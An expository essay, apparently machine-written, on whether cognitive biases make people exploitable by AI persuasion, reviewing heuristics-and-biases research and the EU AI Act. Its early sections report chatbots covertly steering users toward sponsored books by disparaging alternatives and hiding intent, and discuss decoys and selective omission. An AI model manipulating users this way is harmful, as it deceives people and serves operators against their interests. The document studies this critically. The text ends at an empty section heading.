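# Human cognitive biases: exploitable flaws or adaptive heuristics, and what the answer implies for AI persuasion

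## The argument that biases make people exploitable by AI

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard, such as the rules of probability. Psychologists have studied these departures intensively since the 1970s, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the heuristics-and-biases programme, which studies rules of thumb through the errors they produce. Psychologists still disagree about whether the errors are defects of the mind or side effects of rules that usually serve people well. The disagreement now matters in practice because companies build AI systems that advise people and sell to them. If people err in predictable ways, a system that has learned the pattern might use it against them.

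*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", though most participants didn't know this. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and 22.4% of them chose one, about what chance would produce. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. When the chatbot only showed sponsored books first, 26.8% chose one. When the researchers told it to promote those books persuasively, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. Another group saw "Sponsored" labels and read a warning beforehand, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the difference from 61.2% was not statistically significant.

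The chatbot seldom invented facts, though it embellished freely. The best predictor of a sponsored choice was its treatment of the other books, which it qualified with caveats or described in flat, unappealing terms. This is only a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar effect with GPT-4, an older model, which was told not to lie. In a hypothetical choice between two products, about 36% of participants would have switched had the assistant pushed the other one. Most participants noticed the push but were still influenced by it.

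### Persuasion, manipulation and a hard case

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information. One example is "take what the adviser recommends", which saves effort and works well when the adviser is good. Whether it also produces a cognitive bias depends on the standard of comparison. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of biases as errors "that result from reliance on heuristics". This makes heuristics the cause of biases by definition, whereas the definition at the head of this section leaves the cause open.

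Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or subverting their reasoning. Exploitability is how much another party can gain at a person's expense by knowing how that person makes decisions.

The e-book experiment clearly showed that the chatbot redirected people's choices, but it hardly measured exploitability, meaning how much worse off those choices left them. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest. The researchers let everyone swap their book for a dollar. Roughly a third kept the book, and people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as people who had used the search page. Once the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion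 groups.

Fair persuasion is harder to distinguish from manipulation than the definitions suggest. Suppose a shopping assistant compares two laptops using only true statements. It lists six merits of the one its operator wants to sell. For the other, it lists one merit and two faults, and it leaves out the long battery life that this buyer would have cared about most.

Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024), in *Regulating AI*, separate deception, which puts false information into a judgment, from manipulation, which distorts how the judgment is made. The laptop list fits neither description well, since the information is true and the buyer may reason from it without error. El-Sayed and colleagues count "relevant facts" as a means of rational persuasion, but they also list cherry-picking among the persuasive mechanisms that can do harm. They admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice".

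Whether the list is advocacy or manipulation may depend on what the buyer has reason to think it is. A buyer who knows she is dealing with a salesman expects a one-sided list and can discount it, so the list is advocacy. If she believes the assistant is impartial, she will take its silence about the battery to mean there is nothing to report, and the operator profits from her mistake, which makes the same list manipulation. On this view disclosure should matter a great deal, but the "Sponsored" label changed few choices.

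The laptop buyer need not have a cognitive bias, either. Even a perfect reasoner would be misled if they wrongly believed the list was balanced. Manipulation by AI is therefore a broader topic than the exploitation of biases, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### The five premises

The exploitability argument runs from predictable human error to manipulation on a large scale. Authors who rely on it usually state only a part. In full it needs five premises:

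1. Human judgment departs systematically from sound standards.
2. The departures are stable and hard to shed.
3. Whoever knows them can use them against a person's interests.
4. An AI system optimized for influence will do so better than human persuaders.
5. People and institutions will not adapt enough to blunt it.

The conclusion is that AI will be able to manipulate people on a large scale.

Premise 1 looks like the safest of the five, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sound". If an experimenter picks the wrong standard, the error is the experimenter's. The next two sections test this premise, first covering the errors that the heuristics-and-biases programme found, then the case for ecological rationality, the view that one should judge a heuristic by how well it performs in the environment where people use it.

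Premise 2 would be false if debiasing (training or a change of procedure meant to reduce a bias) worked reliably. The evidence on this is in the section on training.

Premise 3 does not follow from premises 1 and 2. People can err predictably in ways that nobody else can profit from, because the error is too small or because no outsider controls what they see. Someone who does control what they see can exploit even an excellent decision rule. The section on why an adaptive heuristic can still be exploited covers the theory, and the section after it covers how far known biases move people outside the laboratory.

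Premise 4 compares machines with human persuaders. One section covers AI systems that researchers aimed at particular biases, and another covers what makes AI conversation persuasive. These are separate questions because a chatbot might out-argue everyone simply by having more relevant facts available.

Premise 5 concerns the response to persuasion. People check what others tell them, including whether a claim is plausible and whether its source is trustworthy, which psychologists call vigilance. The sections on resistance to persuaders and on AI persuasion in everyday use examine whether these checks, and the institutions around them, hold up.

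The argument needs all five premises to be true, which makes it weaker than it sounds. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. The premises are surely not independent, and the conclusion could be true for other reasons, but the calculation is a reason not to treat a long list of biases as most of the argument.

### Who relies on the argument

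Research in human-computer interaction often starts from this argument. Liu (2025), in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, writes that systems used in advertising and political targeting already optimize engagement by "aligning with predictable vulnerabilities", and warns that conversational AI can exploit heuristics to manipulate people at scale. In one of Liu's examples, a student asks for study resources and sees a free textbook, a reasonably priced course and an overpriced "platinum package" that adds little. The package is a decoy that few students will buy, but it makes the paid course look like the sensible middle choice.

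In the same article, Liu calls heuristics adaptive shortcuts and denies that they are failures of reasoning. Liu therefore accepts something close to premise 3 but rejects the most pessimistic reading of premise 1. However, the article is a short research agenda and reports no original experiments.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes how AI can exploit biases without anyone knowing any psychology. A social media recommender learns from clicks, views and shares. Fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A system that trains on behaviour therefore gets better at provoking quick reactions, which become its next round of training data. Lerman's example is the habit of attending to successful people and copying them, which once helped people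 acquire useful skills but may cause envy and distress in a feed full of idealized bodies. If Lerman is right, the "knowing" in premise 3 can be a statistical pattern inside a model, and nobody has to plan the exploitation. The paper is a theoretical synthesis, and Lerman notes that researchers still dispute how far social media causes poor mental health.

In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, built the argument into their definition of manipulation. They count an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change beliefs, preferences or behaviour "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Their list includes anchoring (an initial figure or suggestion pulls later judgments towards it), default options, decoys and framing. They distinguish harm in the outcome, such as lost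 money, from harm in the process, which is damage to a person's autonomy even if things turn out well. They argue that developers should attend to the process, partly because exploiting biases makes a bad outcome more likely. This last claim is premise 3, which they assume more than they demonstrate.

Bolder statements are easy to find. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site published while the Act was still a draft, concludes that "humans don't stand a chance" against algorithms that have people's detailed personal histories and vast computing power.

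### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, now addresses a version of the same concern. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, banned only two kinds of manipulation: harmful "subliminal techniques", which work below the threshold of perception, and harmful exploitation of age or disability. Zhong and colleagues point out that researchers still dispute whether subliminal stimuli influence behaviour much. The European Parliament proposed wider wording in 2023, and much of it is in the final Act.

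Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current text. Point (a) bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", again with material distortion and significant harm as conditions. The July 2026 amendments left both points unchanged but added two prohibitions, on sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent and on child sexual abuse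 material. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), these apply from 2 December 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* link Article 5 to cognitive biases, which the article itself never mentions. They describe manipulative techniques as "typically designed to exploit cognitive biases", psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The Commission does not require anyone to intend the manipulation, since a system may learn such techniques from its training data. Nor does it excuse the provider if the target noticed the attempt but could not resist it. The Commission also draws on consumer law, where the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. The laptop list could violate that principle.

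The ban is narrower than this suggests. It doesn't cover lawful persuasion, and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the Commission's view that personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative". The threshold of significant harm excludes much of the remaining persuasion. The e-books in the 2026 experiment cost $7.40 on average, and a poorly chosen one is hard to call significant harm, although the Commission also considers how many people are affected.

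Point (b) fits the exploitability argument worst, because it protects particular groups and the argument is about nearly everyone. The Commission excludes loneliness from point (b) because anyone may experience it, but allows that point (a) may cover its exploitation. Parliament's 2023 wording would have extended point (b) to "known or predicted personality traits", but the current text has no such clause. None of this is evidence for the five premises, because a legislature can sensibly ban a practice that would be bad if it happened without having shown that it will happen.

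### A strong and a weak version

People who accept the conclusion may hold a strong or a weak version of it. In the strong version, certain inputs take over a person's thinking much as a software exploit takes over a program. In the weak version, AI is merely a better persuader than any human. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) calls the inputs in the strong version "cognitive exploits" and says that superhuman persuasion does not require them. Linch instead describes a system substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, and places current systems still within the human range.

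A software exploit does not have to be plausible to work. If the software analogy holds, a cognitive exploit should likewise move people largely regardless of what they already believe, whom they trust or how much they stand to lose. Without such an exploit, even a very good persuader has to take all three into account.

The two versions also depend on different premises. The strong version needs premises 1 to 3 at full strength, meaning that people must have persistent flaws that give control to whoever triggers them. The weak version depends mostly on premises 4 and 5. It could hold even if people had relatively few biases, because patience, wide knowledge and selective use of facts might be enough to persuade them. The influence it describes can still do harm, since a modest advantage repeated over millions of conversations can shift a market or an election.

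The e-book results seem to fit the weak version of the argument. The chatbot gushed about the promoted books, appealed to the reader's tastes and was lukewarm about everything else. Nearly four in ten people who received this sales pitch still chose another book, even though almost nothing was at stake. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer people could identify the promoted books, but the share choosing one fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. Salvi and colleagues add that a real advertiser could plausibly do better by matching products to customers, since they assigned sponsorship at random. They do not know whether the effect would carry over to expensive purchases.

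## The errors that the heuristics-and-biases programme found

The best evidence for premise 1, that human judgment departs systematically from sound standards, comes from short written problems that Tversky and Kahneman gave to students, doctors and forecasters in the 1970s and early 1980s. Most people got these problems wrong in the same direction.

### Inferring a rule from its mistakes

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) begins with how people judge distance by eye. They rely partly on how sharply they see an object. This rule has some validity because distant objects usually look hazier, but it makes people overestimate distances in poor visibility. Those errors show that people rely on sharpness, whereas correct guesses could have come from any good cue.

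Kahneman and Tversky looked for conditions in which heuristics lead people to misjudge probabilities. They wrote problems in which a suspected heuristic gives one answer and a rule of logic, probability or consistent choice gives another, and checked which answer people gave.

The method can work even when nobody knows the correct answer. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. The researchers told some of them that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the others the reverse. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing evidence as the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Nobody knows how strongly a given sketch points to an engineer, but both groups read the same sketch, so the strength of that evidence cancels out when their odds are compared. The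 odds of "engineer" should therefore be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first group as in the second.

The two groups gave nearly the same answers. The researchers wrote one sketch, of a man named Dick, to be useless as evidence, and both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. When people had no sketch, they used the proportions correctly.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging by representativeness, meaning how closely Dick resembled their idea of an engineer or a lawyer. They also described availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, people who heard a list of names thought it contained more women than men if the women were more famous. In anchoring, people start from some initial number and adjust it too little.

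Later research has qualified the engineer result. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts*, report that people tend to underweight base rates (background proportions such as 70 to 30) rather than ignore them. The weight people give them also depends on how trustworthy the figures seem.

### A number from a wheel of fortune

To demonstrate anchoring, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

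The standard here is that new information should change a belief only if it is relevant to the question. A wheel of fortune has no connection with UN membership, so people's estimates should be the same whether it lands on 10 or 65. The two medians differed, so at least one must be wrong, whatever the true percentage was.

People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median guess was 2,250 in the group that saw the product written as 8 × 7 × 6 and so on, and 512 in the group that saw it starting 1 × 2 × 3. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. Both groups guessed far too low, since the answer is 40,320.

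### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), describes a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

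Judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller violates the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Two things cannot be more likely to be true together than either is alone. If a hundred women fit Linda's description and five of them are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The answers closely followed resemblance. In a longer version with eight statements about Linda, the average rankings by probability and by resemblance had a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers removed the personality sketch and described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

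People may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case they made no error. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out. They asked people to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they changed the plain statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the figure fell to 57%. When they asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. Misreading may explain some of the original 85%, but probably not all of it. Some critics also object to applying the rules of probability to a question about one woman, a dispute covered in the next section.

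A problem about dice avoids most of the ambiguity of ordinary language. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and someone will roll it 20 times. The player picks a sequence and wins $25 if it turns up on successive rolls. One option is red-green-red-red-red, and another is the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence turns up whenever the longer one does, so it is the better bet. Yet 65% of those who played for real money chose the longer one, which has a higher proportion of greens and so looks more like the product of a mostly green die.

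Some changes of wording almost removed the error. Researchers asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the men who met both conditions. Only 25% made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and only 11% did when they also had to estimate the number of men over 55 first. Whoever words the question can therefore greatly affect how many people get it wrong.

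The 1983 article also has an example close to a persuasion technique. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants, mostly professional analysts, estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, and averaged 0.47%. Adding an event cannot make a scenario more likely, but the invasion supplied a cause for the suspension and made a better story. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a lawyer who guesses at a motive may strengthen a case in the same way.

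### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the certain option.

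If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. Their answers violated the standard that a preference should not reverse when only the description changes. This standard is weak, since people can meet it whether they prefer the certain option or the gamble. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves outright. But if the groups were otherwise alike, the 50-percentage-point gap means that at least half of people would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

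Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 600 lives seems less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Likewise, 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so people prefer a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to 400 for certain. The wording matters because it moves the reference point. With "saved", people tend to start from 600 dead, and with "die", from 600 alive.

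Another problem in the same article shows more directly how framing can leave people worse off. The researchers asked 150 people to make two choices at the same time:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) chose the sure gain with the risky loss. Added together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That is $10 better on either outcome at the same odds. When the researchers did the addition for a new group of 86 people, all of them chose the better combination. People chose similarly in a modified version with real money.

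### How the findings have held up

Many well-known results in psychology failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, so it matters whether these ones held up. The "Many Labs" project (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*) retested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. The table shows six of the effects, measured in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

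| Effect | Original d | Replication d | Samples with a significant effect in the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| Framing (disease problem) | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Gambler's fallacy about past rolls | 0.69 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Sunk costs | 0.23 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Flag priming (US samples) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Money priming | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

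The framing effect is about half its original size. Measured in percentage points, the gap between the two wordings is a little under 30 instead of 50. The effect varied across the 36 samples no more than chance would produce, but most samples came from Western, educated and fairly rich populations.

The anchoring figures look even better for the programme, but the project's anchors came from the experimenter rather than a wheel of fortune. Its questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, came from a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman. Someone who doesn't know the height of Everest might reasonably treat a number in the question as a hint. The replications therefore establish that an initial number pulls estimates towards it, but they are weaker evidence that the pull is always a mistake. The comparison with the original 0.93 is also loose, because Jacowitz and Kahneman used a different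 design.

Flag priming and money priming are examples of social priming, the idea that incidental exposure to a cue changes people's attitudes or behaviour. In the flag study, Americans who saw photographs containing their flag reportedly expressed more conservative views afterwards. Another famous claim was that people walk more slowly after reading words connected with old age.

*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of such findings. Only 17% produced a significant effect in the original direction. Of the 18 replications that involved an author of the original study, 12 succeeded, but none of the 52 independent ones did, and the average effect among the independent ones was 0.002. A 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues statistically corrected for bias in the published studies and concluded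 that priming is real. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction is perfect if the published studies are biased enough. The independent replications seem the better guide, because they don't require guessing how many failed experiments went unpublished.

The strong version of the exploitability argument holds that certain inputs take over a person's thinking. Social priming would have been excellent evidence for this if it had replicated, because a trivial cue, unrelated to the decision, was supposed to change people's behaviour without their noticing. The biases that replicated well, such as anchoring and framing, are less like this. In both, people think about the question but give too much weight to a number or description in it.

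Popular accounts have often mixed research on priming with research on heuristics and biases. According to *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology No 140* (2018), a post on a blog about replication, Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* prominently featured the work of John Bargh, a leading priming researcher. Kahneman later questioned that research in an open letter. Readers of the book could easily conclude that priming and anchoring were equally well established.

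### What the founders claimed

Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article calls heuristics "quite useful" in its first paragraph and "usually effective" in its last. In 1983 they wrote that their focus on error "neither assumes nor entails that people are perceptually or cognitively inept". They studied errors to learn how judgment works, much as vision researchers study illusions to learn how sight works. They also admitted that they had designed their problems to produce conjunction errors, so the results don't give an unbiased estimate of how common these errors are. The 85% error rate in the Linda problem, for example, comes from one carefully designed question and doesn't measure how often everyday judgments go wrong.

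Tversky and Kahneman argued that the same mental processes produce both good and bad judgments, and they rejected the idea that people's beliefs are coherent apart from occasional errors. They also found that expertise gives limited protection. On medical versions of the Linda problem, practising internists broke the conjunction rule 91% of the time on average. Their 1974 article reports that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, the value fell outside about 30% of the time, and that this was true of both sophisticated and naive judges.

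Tversky and Kahneman also explained why experience might fail to correct such errors. To discover that you are overconfident, you would have to record everything you had called 90% certain and count how often you were right, which hardly anyone does.

By the founders' own standards, these experiments support premise 1 well. They do not show that departures from those standards are frequent or harmful in ordinary life, which a manipulator would also need. The dollar gambles come closest to showing this, but the loss was $10, and it disappeared once someone added up the numbers.

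### What a list of biases can predict

Roy-Stang and Davies note that researchers have named more than 200 behavioural biases. They add that some biases have several names, that the processes behind them are often unclear, and that nobody has a systematic, scientific way to group them.

With a list this long, it is easy to find a bias that fits almost any mistake after it happens, but much harder to predict the mistake beforehand. For example, the list includes primacy, the tendency to remember the beginning of a series better than the middle, and recency, the tendency to remember the end better. Suppose a customer hears two sales pitches in a row. Primacy favours the first and recency favours the second, so we can't predict from the names alone which pitch will have the advantage.

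The 1974 article contains a similar pair of errors. People who read the sketch of Dick reacted too strongly to worthless evidence, but in another problem people reacted too weakly to good evidence, an error psychologists call conservatism. An urn contains red and white balls, two-thirds of them one colour and one-third the other. Someone draws 20 balls and gets 12 red and 8 white. The odds that the urn is mostly red are 16 to 1, but people typically put them far lower. A psychologist whose list of biases includes both base-rate neglect and conservatism can "explain" either overreaction or underreaction to evidence.

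A theory of how a heuristic works predicts errors better than a name for the bias does. Suppose people must judge whether an urn is two-thirds red or one-third red. If they judge by resemblance, they should attend to the proportion of red balls in a sample and ignore its size. They should then find 4 red balls out of 5 stronger evidence for the mostly red urn than 12 out of 20, and most people do, although the correct odds are 8 to 1 for the smaller sample and 16 to 1 for the larger. Anchoring also predicts the direction of errors. If people start from the chance that a single step succeeds and adjust too little, they will be too optimistic about plans in which every step must succeed. For the same reason, they will underestimate the risk that at least one part of a complex machine fails.

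Even a good theory of this kind predicts groups much better than individuals. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1981 that prospect theory does not describe everyone's preferences well, and that for one pair of gambles it predicted a shift in the group without predicting that each person would switch. In the replicated framing effect, the gap between the two descriptions was just under 30 points. If the wording never pushed anyone in the opposite direction, about seven people in ten would have made the same choice under either description, and the theory does not predict which people would have switched.

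Predictions for a particular situation are not much safer. Klein and colleagues found that the country and the setting made little difference to most effects, but their four anchoring questions produced effects that differed by a factor of two. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, a comment on the project, Monin and Oppenheimer urge researchers to test several versions of each scenario, because effect sizes vary between versions for reasons nobody can yet explain. The disease problem's success in 36 samples is good evidence about that one scenario, but weaker evidence about how a seller's description of a pension or a phone contract will affect a buyer.

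A seller with only the list would therefore have to guess which bias to use on which customer. The seller would probably do better to try two wordings on a few thousand customers and keep the one that sold more. Lerman's social media recommender learns in roughly this way.

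## The case that heuristics are fitted to their environments

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the 1980s that Tversky and Kahneman often applied the wrong standard, and that many of the errors they found are sensible answers to a slightly different question. He and his colleagues defend ecological rationality, the view that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment where people use it.

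Defenders of heuristics make three claims, any of which could be true without the others. People may have understood a problem differently from the experimenter. The format of the numbers may have made the solution hard to see. And a rule that ignores some information may predict better than one that uses all of it.

### The meaning of "probable"

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, began with a dispute among statisticians. Frequentists, the dominant school since the nineteenth century, define a probability as how often something happens over a long series of cases. Linda is a single case, a woman who either is or isn't a bank teller. A strict frequentist therefore holds that the laws of probability do not apply to her, and that people who rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" do not violate those laws.

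Gigerenzer applied the same argument to overconfidence. He and his colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and how confident they were in each answer. In one experiment, average confidence was 67%, but 52% of the answers were correct. After every 50 questions, the researchers also asked people how many they had got right. These estimates averaged 52%, almost exactly the true figure.

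In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky replied that ordinary people do apply probability to single events. Most would agree that a particular man is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and would call the opposite claim a mistake. A patient whose surgeon is "99% confident" would be upset to learn that the surgeon is right only 75% of the time when this confident. Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", the view that no standard applies to such judgments.

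Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's Normative Critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, thinks this overstates Gigerenzer's position. On Vranas's reading, Gigerenzer accepts that there may be standards for single events and complains that researchers assumed one without defending it. The complaint is fair, but the frequentist argument is still a weak defence of the Linda answers, because it would equally excuse someone who gave both rain and no rain tomorrow a 99% chance.

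A better defence is that people answered a different question. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) mainly criticises "content-blind" standards. The conjunction rule holds for anyone, so nobody needs to read the description of Linda to apply it. But listeners normally assume that a speaker has a reason for what they say. If the description matters, "probable" presumably means something like "plausible given what you have just read", which is one of its dictionary meanings.

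Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, tested how students in Munich understood the word "probability" in the Linda problem. After 18 students had answered the problem, the researchers asked them to explain it to an imaginary foreigner who did not know the German word for "probability". The students offered 39 paraphrases, of which only seven were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Another 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fell into each group. Only one of their 55 paraphrases of "frequency" was non-mathematical, and none of them broke the conjunction rule.

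In a further experiment, Hertwig and Gigerenzer first asked people how typical Linda was of each group. This gave the description a purpose, so people no longer had to read the probability question in a way that made the description relevant. The share who broke the conjunction rule fell from 88% to 59%. Among people who thought aloud, it fell from 82% to 27%, and the researchers could not explain the much larger drop.

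These results are consistent with a misunderstanding, but they don't establish how much of the error it explains. The students paraphrased "probability" after they had answered, so some may have described what they had done instead of how they had first read the word. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also attribute almost half of the advantage of frequencies to a difference in the task, since people obey the rule more often when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements. And misunderstanding the word "probable" cannot explain why a majority preferred to bet on the feminist bank teller.

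### An experiment run by both sides

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation was that frequencies help because someone who estimates the number of bank tellers and then the number of feminist bank tellers can see that the second group is part of the first. If so, people who estimate only one of the numbers would still judge by resemblance, because they have no second group to compare.

To test this, Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford students about 1,000 women like Linda. Some students estimated both how many were bank tellers and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists", and 64% of them obeyed the conjunction rule. Two other groups each estimated only one of these numbers, choosing from a scale of ranges. The median answer was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for "bank tellers and active feminists". These answers could not both be right, although no individual in these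 groups had contradicted themselves.

Ralph Hertwig objected that the word "and" is ambiguous. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes everyone who is either, and some students might likewise have counted all the bank tellers plus all the active feminists. When Hertwig changed the phrase to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average estimate fell from 337 women in 1,000 to 125, about the same as for bank tellers alone.

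After exchanging replies, Hertwig and Kahneman designed experiments together, and Barbara Mellers collected the data as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the results. The two agreed on the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as "bank tellers or feminists". Hertwig predicted that this wording would eliminate the error, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Separate groups of American students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each phrase. Some also judged unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers.

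| Average estimate out of 100 women | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one filler category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Experiment 2: no fillers | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Experiment 3: five fillers, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. Hertwig then proposed removing the filler, and this time his prediction held. Kahneman proposed adding more fillers and asking people to rank the categories first, and the error returned. Neither had expected the fillers to matter so much. They agreed that a filler leads people to compare categories, which makes the error more likely, but they disagreed about why.

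Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" is only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people override the representativeness heuristic under some conditions. The error was also less general than the fame of the Linda problem suggests, since a similar story about a man named James, who might be an artist or a Republican, produced no error in the first experiment. The argument about "and" continued for years, and Tentori and Crupi (2011) dispute a later version of Hertwig's case in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*.

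### Who gives the standard answer

Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, tested whether the textbook answers to these problems are the right standard by looking at who gives them. If a textbook answer only reflected the experimenter's misunderstanding, more able people would have no obvious reason to prefer it. They found that people who score higher on tests of cognitive ability more often give the textbook answer to many of the disputed problems, including the Linda problem. They concluded that the textbook standard is usually appropriate and that many of the other answers are real mistakes.

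The same research is evidence that the mistakes are more than slips of attention. Hitchcock (2000), reviewing Stanovich's work, reports that people who did badly on one type of reasoning test tended to do badly on others, which would not happen if the mistakes were random slips.

However, the relationship with ability is modest. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, intelligence correlates with performance on such tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Squaring these figures shows that intelligence statistically accounts for only about 4% to 12% of the differences between people. The pattern also did not hold on some base-rate problems, where people who gave the Bayesian answer were no more able than the rest.

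Stanovich and West's inference also has a gap, because people who do well on tests may be better at guessing what a tester wants. A clever student might recognise the Linda problem as an exercise in logic and ignore the description, while a less experienced one might treat it as ordinary conversation. Their finding is good evidence that the standard answer is not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that everyone who missed that answer reasoned badly.

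### The same numbers as percentages and as counts

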